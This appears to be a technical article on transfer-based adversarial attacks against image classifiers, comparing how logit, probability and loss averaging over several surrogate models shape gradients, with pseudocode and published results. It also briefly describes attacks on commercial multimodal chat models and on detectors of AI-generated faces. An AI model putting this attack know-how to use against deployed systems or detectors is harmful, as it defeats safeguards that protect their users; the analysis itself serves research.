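# Averaging logits, probabilities or losses when an adversarial attack uses several surrogate models

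## Attacking with several surrogate models, and three places to combine them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, the alteration is a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. For example, a person still sees a pug in the altered picture, but the classifier labels it "sea lion", often with high confidence.

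*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced this weakness to neural networks behaving almost linearly. A linear score is a weighted sum of all the pixel values. If there are n values, with weights of average magnitude m, and an attacker moves each value by a small amount ε in the harmful direction, the score shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixel values, even though no single value moves by more than ε. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 such values.

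Researchers cap the alteration so that it stays hard to see. They usually limit its maximum norm, written L∞, so that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than ε. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) sets ε to 16, about 6% of that range, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, gives the same figure as common practice. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses 8 in its main tests on classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), by a different Liu, Chen and colleagues, sets no per-pixel cap in its main attacks and instead reports the root-mean-square change, which was about 30 for the targeted images made on several models. No image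 under a cap of 16 can change that much, so the paper's success rates are not directly comparable with later ones.

An attacker's method depends on what they know about the classifier. With full access, they can compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes as each pixel value increases. Without that access, some attackers send the classifier many queries and work from its answers. Others use a transfer attack, in which they craft the image on a surrogate model, a classifier they can fully inspect, and then try it on the hidden classifier, called the victim model. Transfer attacks can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, classifiers with different architectures or training data often fail on the same adversarial example.

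Adversarial images often transfer between models, but not always, and an attack on a single surrogate can end up exploiting a quirk of that one model. In 2016, Liu and colleagues mapped how five classifiers label the images on a plane passing through one photograph. The region that VGG-16, a widely used network, labelled correctly contained a small hole where its labels were wrong. The other four models had no such hole, so an image that lands in it fools VGG-16 but does not transfer. They hypothesised that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool one more. Dong and colleagues compared this to ordinary machine learning, where more training data usually improves generalisation. In their analogy, the attacker "trains" an image and the surrogates are the training data.

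*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an image's transferability error as the gap between its average loss over all classifiers of a given kind and the highest average loss that any allowed image could reach. For a squared-error loss, this gap equals a constant minus two terms, the average classifier's loss on the image and the variance of the classifiers' predictions. An attacker therefore benefits from surrogates that the image fools badly and that disagree with one another, although these two aims trade off. The 2024 scaling study by Liu and colleagues tested up to 64 surrogates and found that targeted success rises roughly with the logarithm of their number, given an optimiser that keeps the models' gradients from cancelling out. Both papers use a plain average of losses as the attacker's objective, so they provide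 evidence on how many surrogates to use but hardly any on where to combine them.

### From logits to a loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and here $l_c$ is the logit of class c. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change these probabilities, but dividing every logit by a constant, called the temperature, does. A temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Some attacks deliberately use this scaling. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a targeted attack that includes such a scaling coefficient in its loss.

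The cross-entropy loss for a class y is $J = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to y. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. In the example above, the loss on the first class is 0.41.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim predicts any wrong class, so the attacker raises the loss on the true class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim predicts a class the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker lowers the loss on that class. Targeted attacks are much harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 iterations for them, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks. Instead of cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues (2016) raised $\log(1-p_y)$ for untargeted attacks, which also lowers the true class's probability but has a different gradient.

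### One attack, step by step

Most comparisons of the fusion rules rest on the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced. It builds on a one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues that moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. MI-FGSM takes T smaller steps and keeps a running total g of past gradients. With one surrogate and an untargeted goal, each iteration goes like this:

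1. Feed the current image through the surrogate and read off the logits.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the true class.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient of that loss, one number per pixel value.
4. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Multiply g by a decay factor μ and add the divided gradient to it.
5. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in g.
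6. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255.

For a targeted attack the loss is the one on the target class, and step 5 moves against the sign of g.

The usual settings are ε = 16, T = 10, α = ε/T = 1.6 and μ = 1. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) note in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* that later work adopted ten iterations as the default without much checking. Ten steps of 1.6 cannot change a pixel value by more than 16, so Dong and colleagues could omit clipping to ε from their listing. Later versions include it, and an attacker who takes larger steps or more of them needs it.

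Gradients vary greatly in size between iterations, and the division in step 4 keeps a single very large one from dominating the running total. With μ = 1, g is the sum of all the gradients so far, each scaled to the same L1 norm. If μ were 0, the division would have no effect, because the signed step ignores the overall size of its input.

In the ensemble attack by Dong and colleagues, the attacker combines the models' outputs, computes one loss and one gradient, and then divides that gradient by its norm. Because the division comes after the models are combined, it evens out the gradient's size across iterations but not across models. If an attacker sums two surrogates' losses with equal weights, and their separate gradients have L1 norms of 10 and 1, dividing the combined gradient by its norm shrinks both contributions by the same factor. The first model still contributes ten times as much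 as the second.

### The three rules

Take K surrogates with logit vectors $l_1, \dots, l_K$ and probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and let y be the class of interest: the true class in an untargeted attack, the target class in a targeted one. Each surrogate has a weight $w_k \geq 0$, and the weights sum to 1. Logit fusion averages before the softmax:

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log\left[\text{softmax}\left(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\right)\right]_y$$

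Probability fusion averages after the softmax and before the logarithm:

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_{k,y}$$

Loss fusion lets each surrogate compute its own loss and averages those:

$$J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_k w_k \left(-\log p_{k,y}\right)$$

Experiments nearly always give each of the K models an equal weight of 1/K. An exception is Dong and colleagues' winning untargeted entry in a 2017 competition, which combined the logits of eight models, giving seven of them equal weight and the eighth a quarter of that.

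In code the choice comes down to one line:

```
x_adv = x;  g = 0;  alpha = eps / T
repeat T times:
    for each surrogate k:  l[k] = logits of k at x_adv

    # keep exactly one of these three lines
    J = -log( softmax( sum_k w[k] * l[k] )[y] )     # logit fusion
    J = -log( sum_k w[k] * softmax(l[k])[y] )       # probability fusion
    J = sum_k w[k] * ( -log( softmax(l[k])[y] ) )   # loss fusion

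    d = gradient of J with respect to x_adv
    g = mu * g + d / L1_norm(d)
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)      # minus for a targeted attack
    x_adv = clip(x_adv) to within eps of x, and to [0, 255]
return x_adv
```

The three rules can give very different losses for the same image. Take two surrogates that sort images into two classes. The first has logits of 4 for the true class and 0 for the other, so it gives the true class a probability of 0.98. The second has logits of 0 and 1 and gives the true class a probability of 0.27, which means the attack has already fooled it. With equal weights, logit fusion averages the logits to 2 and 0.5, so the ensemble still gives the true class a probability of 0.82, for a loss of 0.20. Probability fusion averages 0.98 and 0.27 to 0.63, for a loss of 0.47. Loss fusion averages the separate losses of 0.02 and 1.31 to 0.67, almost all of which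 comes from the surrogate that the attack has already fooled.

Probability fusion takes the arithmetic mean of the surrogates' probabilities for y. Loss fusion in effect takes their geometric mean, because an average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean. Logit fusion also takes the geometric mean, but for every class, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Logit fusion and loss fusion differ only in this rescaling, which brings the rival classes of all the surrogates into one shared sum. The attack uses only the gradient of J, not its value, so these differences matter only through their effect on the gradient.

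The rules also differ in what they require of the surrogates. Logit fusion adds whole vectors entry by entry, so every surrogate must have the same classes in the same order. Models trained on ImageNet, the 1,000-class photograph collection that most of these studies use, already meet this condition. Probability fusion is slightly less strict. Its loss uses only one entry per model, so every surrogate must include the class of interest, but the other classes could in principle differ. Loss fusion requires only that each model have a loss of its own, so the surrogates don't need to share a list of classes or even have classes.

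This is why attacks on newer systems tend to use loss fusion. To attack commercial chat models that accept pictures, the 2024 scaling study uses CLIP image encoders as surrogates, which turn a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) rather than class scores. For each encoder, the attacker computes a loss on the distance between the embedding of the altered picture and that of a picture of the target, then averages these losses. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a weighted sum of one distance loss per encoder, and recomputes the weights as each encoder's similarity score changes. The victim's class list does not restrict the choice of rule. Liu and colleagues tried their 2016 images on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose labels differ from ImageNet's, and judged by eye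 whether its answers were wrong.

### Who proposed which rule

Liu and colleagues proposed probability fusion in 2016. Their formula averages the softmax outputs and then takes the negative logarithm for the target class. Dong and colleagues added logit fusion and loss fusion the following year. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the three formulas with this attribution, and Wang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues attribute them the same way.

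Other papers misattribute these averaging rules. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Selective Ensemble Attack, credits the 2016 paper with averaging losses and Dong's team with averaging logits and probabilities. Its formula for logit averaging also mistakenly places the sum outside the loss. Read literally, the formula describes loss fusion with every model's logits divided by the number of models. The paper's step-by-step listing fuses the logits first, so the attack itself is ordinary logit fusion. When a paper compares its results with "the" ensemble baseline of 2016, readers have to check the formula or the code to know which rule was used.

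The confusion may go back to the 2016 paper, though this is a guess. For their targeted attack, Liu and colleagues computed a separate update for each model with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, and then added the four updates to the image. That sounds more like summing over models than taking the gradient of one averaged probability. If each update came from that model's own loss, the experiment was closer to loss fusion, with the models' gradients scaled to similar sizes, than to the paper's formula. Their description is consistent with both readings.

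## What the gradients of the three rules show

The chain rule splits the gradient of the fused loss J into two parts. One is the derivative of the loss with respect to each surrogate's logits, which depends on the fusion rule. The other is the derivative of those logits with respect to the pixel values, which is the same whichever rule the attacker picks. If the matrix $G_k$ holds the second part for surrogate k, with a row for each class and a column for each pixel value, then

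$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k G_k^{\top}\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial l_k}$$

The gradient $\partial J / \partial l_k$, a vector with one entry per class, is enough to compare the rules on a given image.

### The three derivatives

Take a single classifier first. Putting the softmax formula into $J = -\log p_y$ gives

$$J = -l_y + \log \sum_j e^{l_j}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class c is $p_c$, minus 1 if c is the class of interest y. As a vector, this is the residual $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is the one-hot vector for y. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class as y, the residual is −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Its entries always sum to zero. An untargeted attacker follows the residual, which lowers the true class's logit and raises each rival's in proportion to that rival's probability. A targeted attacker goes in the opposite direction.

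Loss fusion adds up separate losses, so each surrogate keeps its own residual, scaled by its weight:

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{loss}}}{\partial l_k} = w_k\,(p_k - e_y)$$

Logit fusion applies one softmax to the averaged logits. Call the resulting probabilities q. The residual of that softmax is $q - e_y$, and surrogate k's logits enter the average with weight $w_k$, so

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{logit}}}{\partial l_k} = w_k\,(q - e_y)$$

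All the surrogates now share one residual, whatever each of them predicts on its own.

Probability fusion needs one more step. The derivative of $p_{k,y}$ with respect to the logit of class c is $p_{k,y}(1 - p_{k,y})$ if c is y, and $-p_{k,y}\,p_{k,c}$ otherwise. Differentiating the outer logarithm divides this by the averaged probability, and the result is

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{prob}}}{\partial l_k} = r_k\,(p_k - e_y), \qquad r_k = \frac{w_k\, p_{k,y}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_{j,y}}$$

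Each surrogate again has its own residual, but the weights $r_k$ replace the attacker's weights. They sum to 1, and $r_k$ increases with the probability that surrogate $k$ assigns to y.

### Three surrogates, read twice

Suppose three equally weighted surrogates, each with two classes, give y probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. The size of a surrogate's residual is $1 - p_{k,y}$, so the sizes are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. Loss fusion divides the total in that proportion, so the surrogates' shares are about 0.7%, 33% and 66%. For logit fusion, the surrogates' leads (the logit of y minus the logit of the other class) are 4.6, 0 and −4.6. They average to 0, so q gives y a probability of 0.5 and every surrogate gets the same residual, a third of the total. Probability fusion multiplies the three residual sizes by the weights $r_k$, which are 0.66, 0.33 and 0.007, so the shares are about 4%, 93% and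 4%.

| Probability of y | Loss fusion | Logit fusion | Probability fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.0% | 33.3% | 3.7% |

These are shares of the residual. A surrogate's share of the pixel gradient also depends on $G_k$, and therefore on the scale of its logits. With more than two classes, the shares under loss fusion and probability fusion stay the same, because the residual still takes $1 - p_{k,y}$ from class $y$ and spreads that amount over the other classes.

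In an untargeted attack, y is the true class. The surrogate that gives y a probability of 0.01 already misclassifies the image, yet loss fusion puts 66% of the residual on it and only 0.7% on the surrogate at 0.99, which still classifies the image correctly. In a targeted attack, y is the target class, and the same weighting helps the attacker because the surrogate at 0.01 is furthest from predicting the target and the one at 0.99 already predicts it. Probability fusion concentrates on the surrogate with the intermediate probability in both cases.

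An untargeted attack usually starts from a picture that every surrogate classifies correctly, rather than from such a mixed state. With true-class probabilities of 0.9999, 0.999 and 0.99, loss fusion and probability fusion both put about 90% of the residual on the least confident surrogate, 9% on the next and 0.9% on the most confident. Logit fusion still gives each a third. As the attack lowers the least confident surrogate's true-class probability, probability fusion reduces that surrogate's weight $r_k$ and shifts the attack to the others, whereas under loss fusion its residual keeps growing towards 1.

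A targeted attack instead starts with every surrogate giving the target almost no probability. If three surrogates give it probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the residuals all have a size close to 1, so loss fusion gives each surrogate a third of the weight, just as logit fusion does. Probability fusion puts 99% of the weight on the first surrogate, which happens to give the target the highest probability. From the algebra alone, one would expect logit and loss fusion to start a targeted attack in much the same way and to differ later, once some surrogates predict the target and others do not.

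*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for the untargeted reading. It reports an attack on four vision transformers (classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches) using a plain average of losses. Visformer-S had the highest loss throughout the attack, and nearly 100% of the images fooled it. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B-Dis had low losses, and fewer than 80% of the images fooled them, even though the attacker had full access to both. Cao and colleagues conclude that the image overfits to the high-loss surrogates because they dominate the gradient. The pattern alone does not prove this, since a surrogate that is easier to fool would also end up with a high loss and a high attack success rate.

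Their remedy provides better evidence. It weights each surrogate by $(L_{\max}/L_k)^b$, where $L_k$ is the surrogate's current loss, $L_{\max}$ is the highest loss in the set and $b$ is a chosen exponent, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This raised success on the surrogates that had lagged behind. In the three-model example, setting $b = 1$ would change loss fusion's shares from 0.7%, 33% and 66% to about 52%, 37% and 11%, which reverses their order. By the same arithmetic, using these weights unchanged in a targeted attack would shift weight towards the surrogates that already predict the target class.

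*TREND* (2020) describes a similar problem, which it calls "gradient domination", where one model's gradient tends to dominate the average, especially when the attack is weak. This would follow from the algebra, because a weak attack leaves the surrogates near their starting point, where their residuals can differ by factors of ten or a hundred. *TREND* proposes taking the sign of each model's gradient separately, then either averaging the signs or using only the directions on which all the models agree. Both methods discard the size of each residual, which removes most of the difference between the shares in the table.

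### The rival classes under logit fusion

The shared residual has another effect that the two-class example doesn't show. With more than two classes, q also determines which other classes gain when the true class loses, for all the surrogates at once.

Suppose two surrogates classify an input into three classes, and the first class is the true one. The first surrogate has logits of 4, 5 and 0, so it predicts the second class. The second has logits of 4, 0 and 5, so it predicts the third. Each gives the true class a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.32 under both loss fusion and probability fusion. The averaged logits are 4, 2.5 and 2.5, which make the true class the most likely, with a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37.

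Under loss fusion, the attacker would keep pushing the first surrogate mostly towards the second class and the second surrogate mostly towards the third. Under logit fusion, both wrong classes get equal shares of the residual at first. Once one of them has a higher average logit, it gets the larger share in both surrogates, so the attack tends to push all the surrogates towards the same wrong class. An error shared by several surrogates plausibly transfers better than errors specific to each one. This would be a second reason for logit fusion to do well in untargeted attacks, but it is an inference, and testing it would require recording which wrong classes the surrogates and the victim choose. The effect should matter less in targeted attacks, where the target class already provides a common direction.

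### What a high or a low loss guarantees

The gradient describes one step. How the three losses relate in size indicates what an attacker has achieved after many steps. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, which is Jensen's inequality. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, because $\log \sum_j e^{l_j}$ is convex and $-l_y$ is linear. The negative logarithm is convex in the probability. Therefore

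$$J_{\text{logit}} \le J_{\text{loss}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\text{prob}} \le J_{\text{loss}}$$

Neither of the two fused losses is always the smaller one.

The mean loss of the separate surrogates is at least as high as the fused loss. So when an untargeted attacker raises the fused loss to a high value, the mean loss must be high too. A targeted attacker, who lowers the loss, has no similar guarantee, because the fused loss can be low while the mean loss is still high.

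The gap between logit fusion and loss fusion has an exact form:

$$J_{\text{loss}} = J_{\text{logit}} + \sum_k w_k\, D(q\,\|\,p_k)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The second term measures how far the surrogates disagree with their fused prediction. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves this for equally weighted models as one case of a more general rule. Under that rule, the ensemble's loss equals the average loss minus the disagreement for a family of losses that includes squared error. In the three-model example, the mean loss of 1.77 is the sum of the fused-logit loss, 0.69, and the disagreement, 1.08.

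The mean loss is the sum of the fused loss and the disagreement between surrogates, which may be the simplest explanation of why the best rule could depend on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker raises the mean loss, and can do so partly by increasing disagreement, driving one surrogate further into error while the others stay right. A targeted attacker lowers both terms, so the surrogates must favour the target and also agree with one another. Loss fusion therefore rewards disagreement in untargeted attacks and penalises it in targeted ones, while logit fusion omits the disagreement term in both cases.

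Yao and colleagues' finding that disagreement among surrogates helps an attacker seems to conflict with this, but they measure an attack by its average loss rather than its success rate. One very wrong model can raise the average loss as much as several slightly wrong ones, while a success rate counts each fooled model once.

Two extreme cases show how loose the guarantees are. Each has three equally weighted surrogates with two classes, and the first column gives the leads of y.

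| Leads of y | Logit fusion loss | Probability fusion loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, −5, −5 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 3.34 |
| −20, 5, 5 | 3.37 | 0.41 | 6.67 |

If the first row is read as a targeted attack, only one surrogate predicts the target, but its lead is so large that it dominates the average and brings the fused-logit loss close to zero. A single surrogate with a large enough lead could bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero. If the second row is read as an untargeted attack, two surrogates still recognise the picture, yet logit fusion and loss fusion both give a high loss. Only the probability-fusion loss is low enough to show that the attack has mostly failed.

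In an untargeted attack with probability fusion, the loss sets an upper limit on the probability that any surrogate assigns to the true class. With K equally weighted surrogates, a loss of J means their average probability for the true class is $e^{-J}$, so none of them can assign it more than $K e^{-J}$. For three surrogates and a loss of 3, that limit is about 0.15.

In targeted attacks, probability fusion is weak for the same reason. Once one surrogate gives the target a probability of 1, the average is at least 1/K, so the loss is at most $\log K$ even if none of the others has moved. Suppose three surrogates start with target probabilities of one in a million, a loss of 13.8 each. Fooling one of them completely reduces the probability-fusion loss to 1.10, but the mean loss only to 9.2. The gradient is also slow to shift to the other two. When the first surrogate has reached 0.999 and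 the others are still at one in a million, 99.8% of the residual is on the first, compared with 0.05% under loss fusion. The probability-fusion loss guarantees that every surrogate gives the target some probability only when it is below $\log\frac{K}{K-1}$, or 0.41 for three surrogates.

The targeted attack in *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes account of this difference. It tries to make detectors of AI-generated faces accept a fake picture as real. The attack takes most of its gradients from the weighted sum of three surrogates' losses, but scores finished candidates by the averaged probability of "real". The paper cites Jensen's inequality as the reason for keeping the two quantities separate. The inequality's direction supports this choice, since a low summed loss guarantees a high averaged probability but the reverse does not hold. One component, which changes a small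 number of pixels, averages logits instead, so the attack uses all three kinds of average.

Research on training ensembles provides an indirect check. Training is like a targeted attack in that it lowers the loss on a chosen class, but it changes the networks instead of the picture. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that networks trained on the loss of their averaged softmax outputs did worse than those trained separately or on averaged scores. It attributes this to a less stable gradient, which involves products of probabilities that can be very small. Working with log-probabilities would avoid the numerical part of that problem, but it would not change the weights $r_k$, which favour whichever network is already doing best.

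Averaging logits in training has a mixed record. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, cites earlier work by Jeffares and colleagues in which training deep ensembles on one joint loss consistently failed. Its own models, trained on averaged logits, gave more extreme predictions for single trials than would have been optimal, a kind of spread that a fused loss permits, but they still performed better for it. The missing guarantee is therefore a real gap, but it does not always do harm.

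### Product and mixture

These guarantees follow from the kind of average each rule takes. Logit fusion takes a rescaled geometric mean of the models' probabilities, which is a form of product of experts. Probability fusion takes their arithmetic mean, which is a mixture. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* gives an example with two models that assign a class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. Their log-odds of 0.85 and 3.48 average to 2.16, a probability of 0.896, while the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 0.835.

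A surrogate that gives a class almost no probability can pull the fused probability close to zero in a product, but in a mixture it can remove only its own share. A mixture therefore keeps the true class's probability well above zero until every surrogate gives that class little probability, which suits an untargeted attacker. It also makes the target look plausible as soon as one surrogate gives it a high probability, which does not suit a targeted attacker. If someone picks a surrogate at random according to the weights $w_k$, draws a class from its probabilities and gets y, then $r_k$ is the probability that they picked surrogate k.

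In most experiments, logit fusion beats probability fusion on untargeted attacks, although these guarantees alone would make probability fusion the best rule. We can only guess at the reason from the algebra. An attack of ten signed steps may rarely get far enough for the guarantees to matter. The first few steps may matter more, and in those steps probability fusion puts nearly all the weight on the least confident surrogate, while logit fusion spreads it evenly.

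### Losses for which logit and loss fusion coincide

The differences so far between logit fusion and loss fusion come from the curvature of cross-entropy, and they disappear when the loss is linear in the logits. Some targeted attacks use such a loss, the logit loss $-l_y$, which raises the target's logit. Averaging the logits and averaging the losses then give the same expression, $-\sum_k w_k l_{k,y}$. Its derivative with respect to surrogate k's logits is $-w_k e_y$, so the two attacks are identical at every step. Probability fusion has no counterpart because the logit loss involves no probabilities.

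A margin loss is nearly linear. For a targeted attack it is

$$\max_{j \ne y} l_j - l_y$$

the amount by which the strongest rival beats the target. The maximum is convex, so the margin loss of the averaged logits is never larger than the average of the separate margin losses. The two are equal when a single class is the strongest rival in every surrogate, and their gradients then agree as well. If one surrogate's strongest rival is a bulldog and another's is a sea lion, loss fusion lowers both and logit fusion lowers only the class with the highest average.

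Carlini and Wagner's form clips the loss at a set level, so a surrogate stops contributing once the target leads by enough. Clipping makes the rules differ greatly again. Suppose the target's leads in three surrogates are 5, −1 and −1, the strongest rival is the same in all three, and the clip is at zero. Under loss fusion, the first surrogate contributes no gradient and the attack continues on the other two. Under logit fusion, the average lead is 1, which is past the clip, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops with two surrogates still not fooled.

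*Strength in Numbers* (2018) tried several such choices while attacking a defensive ensemble of four networks to which the attacker had full access. The aim was to fool the networks' combined prediction. Among the attacks that avoided the softmax, the strongest used the mean loss over the networks, which clearly beat using the largest loss. Clipping each network's loss made the attacks weaker, perhaps because one badly fooled network can help change the combined prediction. This result doesn't necessarily count against dropping fooled models from the gradient when the attacker needs to fool every surrogate in the hope of fooling another model, since fooling one surrogate badly doesn't help with that.

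### Two published explanations

Dong and colleagues justify fusing logits on the grounds that logits capture the logarithmic relationships between the predicted probabilities. Fusing them therefore combines the "fine detailed outputs" of all the models, whose weaknesses are then easy to find. *HEDGE* (2026), which combines five models to detect AI-generated pictures, argues similarly that the softmax squeezes large differences between logits into probabilities close to 0 or 1, so averaging after that step can hide disagreement.

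The argument has some force against probability fusion. If one of three surrogates raises its probability from 0.99 to 0.9999, the average probability rises by only 0.003, but the average logit lead rises by 1.5, enough to change the fused prediction noticeably.

The argument does not explain why logit fusion should beat loss fusion, which also averages logarithms. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging log-probabilities and averaging logits give class scores that differ only by a constant, which the softmax ignores. An attacker who averaged the full vectors of log-probabilities and then applied a softmax would therefore be doing logit fusion. Loss fusion keeps only the entry for y from each surrogate's vector. Logit fusion also uses the entries for the rival classes, and as a result all the surrogates share one residual in the gradient. Whether that makes weaknesses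 "easily discovered" has to be tested by experiment.

Zhang and colleagues give a more technical explanation in an appendix to *Bag of Tricks*. They write down a derivative for each rule and conclude that logit fusion has a "much stronger gradient" than the other two. Their formulas do not match the ones derived above. The table compares the two sets of formulas for equal weights. In it, $e_{y,c}$ is 1 if c is the class of interest and 0 otherwise.

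| Rule | Derivative for surrogate k and class c | As printed in *Bag of Tricks* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss fusion | $\frac{1}{K}(p_{k,c} - e_{y,c})$ | $p_{k,c} - e_{y,c}$ |
| Logit fusion | $\frac{1}{K}(q_c - e_{y,c})$ | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_m p_{m,c} - e_{y,c}$ |
| Probability fusion | $r_k\,(p_{k,c} - e_{y,c})$ | $\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_m p_{m,c} - e_{y,c}\right)(1 - p_{k,c})\,p_{k,c}$ |

The printed formula in the first row differs harmlessly, because it sums the losses instead of averaging them. The one in the second row uses the mean of the surrogates' probabilities instead of the softmax of the mean logits. The stated objective for logit fusion also omits the softmax and takes the logarithm of an averaged logit, which is undefined when that average is negative. In the third row, the factor $(1 - p_{k,c})\,p_{k,c}$ makes the gradient look weak, but the correct formula also divides by the averaged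 probability, which largely undoes this when that probability is small. At the start of the targeted attack described earlier, with probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the printed formula gives a derivative of about 0.001 with respect to the first surrogate's target logit, while the correct size is 0.99.

The conclusion would not follow even if the printed formulas were right, because the printed derivatives for loss fusion and logit fusion have the same total over all K surrogates. With the correct formulas, logit fusion can have the smaller residual. For two surrogates that give the true class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, the total residual is 0.37 under loss fusion and 0.18 under logit fusion. At the start of an untargeted attack, with probabilities of 0.9999, 0.999 and 0.99, the total is 0.0037 under loss fusion and 0.001 under logit fusion. With two classes, logit fusion has the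 smaller residual whenever every surrogate gives the true class the higher probability, because $1 - p_{k,y}$ is a convex function of the lead in that range.

A larger gradient would not help. If a fusion rule multiplied the whole gradient by a hundred, MI-FGSM's division by the L1 norm would remove the factor and the perturbed image would be the same. Some listings in *Bag of Tricks* omit this division. In those versions, a constant factor still has no effect on the signs, but a factor that changed from step to step would alter how much the early gradients count. A rule can therefore help only by changing the gradient's direction, which it does by weighting the surrogates and rival classes differently.

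The appendix also ranks the methods, placing sequential attacks on the surrogates first, followed by logit, probability and loss fusion. This ranking could be right even though its derivation is wrong. The appendix's remark that the derivative for each surrogate depends on the others' predictions under logit and probability fusion, through q or $r_k$, still holds after the correction. Under loss fusion, each surrogate's residual is the same as if the others were absent.

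## Experiments on untargeted attacks

The advice to average logits goes back to an experiment that Dong and colleagues ran in 2017. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly, and compared the methods on four of those networks: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. In each round they attacked three networks together, with equal weights, and used the fourth as the victim. No pixel value could change by more than 16.

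They repeated every round with three attack algorithms. FGSM, by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel value by 16 in a single step. I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6, and MI-FGSM adds momentum to these steps. Each cell in the table gives the success rate on the three attacked models, then the hold-out success rate, both in per cent.

| Victim | Attack | Logit fusion | Probability fusion | Loss fusion |
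|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | FGSM | 55.7 / 45.7 | 52.3 / 42.7 | 50.5 / 42.2 |
| | I-FGSM | 99.7 / 72.1 | 95.1 / 62.7 | 93.8 / 63.1 |
| | MI-FGSM | 99.6 / 87.9 | 97.1 / 83.3 | 97.0 / 81.9 |
| Inception-v4 | FGSM | 56.1 / 39.9 | 50.9 / 36.5 | 49.3 / 36.2 |
| | I-FGSM | 99.8 / 61.0 | 95.5 / 52.4 | 93.9 / 50.2 |
| | MI-FGSM | 99.5 / 81.2 | 97.1 / 77.4 | 96.1 / 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | FGSM | 57.2 / 38.8 | 52.1 / 35.8 | 50.7 / 35.2 |
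| | I-FGSM | 99.5 / 54.4 | 97.1 / 46.9 | 96.2 / 45.9 |
| | MI-FGSM | 99.5 / 76.5 | 98.0 / 73.9 | 97.4 / 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | FGSM | 53.5 / 35.9 | 51.9 / 34.6 | 50.4 / 34.1 |
| | I-FGSM | 99.6 / 43.5 | 99.9 / 41.0 | 98.2 / 40.1 |
| | MI-FGSM | 99.6 / 69.6 | 99.8 / 67.0 | 98.8 / 65.2 |

Logit fusion has the highest hold-out rate in all twelve rows. Averaged over the four victims, it beats probability fusion by 2.7 points with FGSM, 7.0 with I-FGSM and 3.4 with MI-FGSM. It beats loss fusion by 3.2, 7.9 and 6.2 points, respectively.

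Logit fusion did not always win on the attacked models, though Dong and colleagues write that it wins "consistently" there too. With ResNet-152 held out, probability fusion fooled the attacked models slightly more often, by 99.9% to 99.6% with I-FGSM and by 99.8% to 99.6% with MI-FGSM. On the victim, probability fusion beat loss fusion in eleven rows, but loss fusion was ahead by 63.1% to 62.7% with Inception-v3 held out and I-FGSM as the attack.

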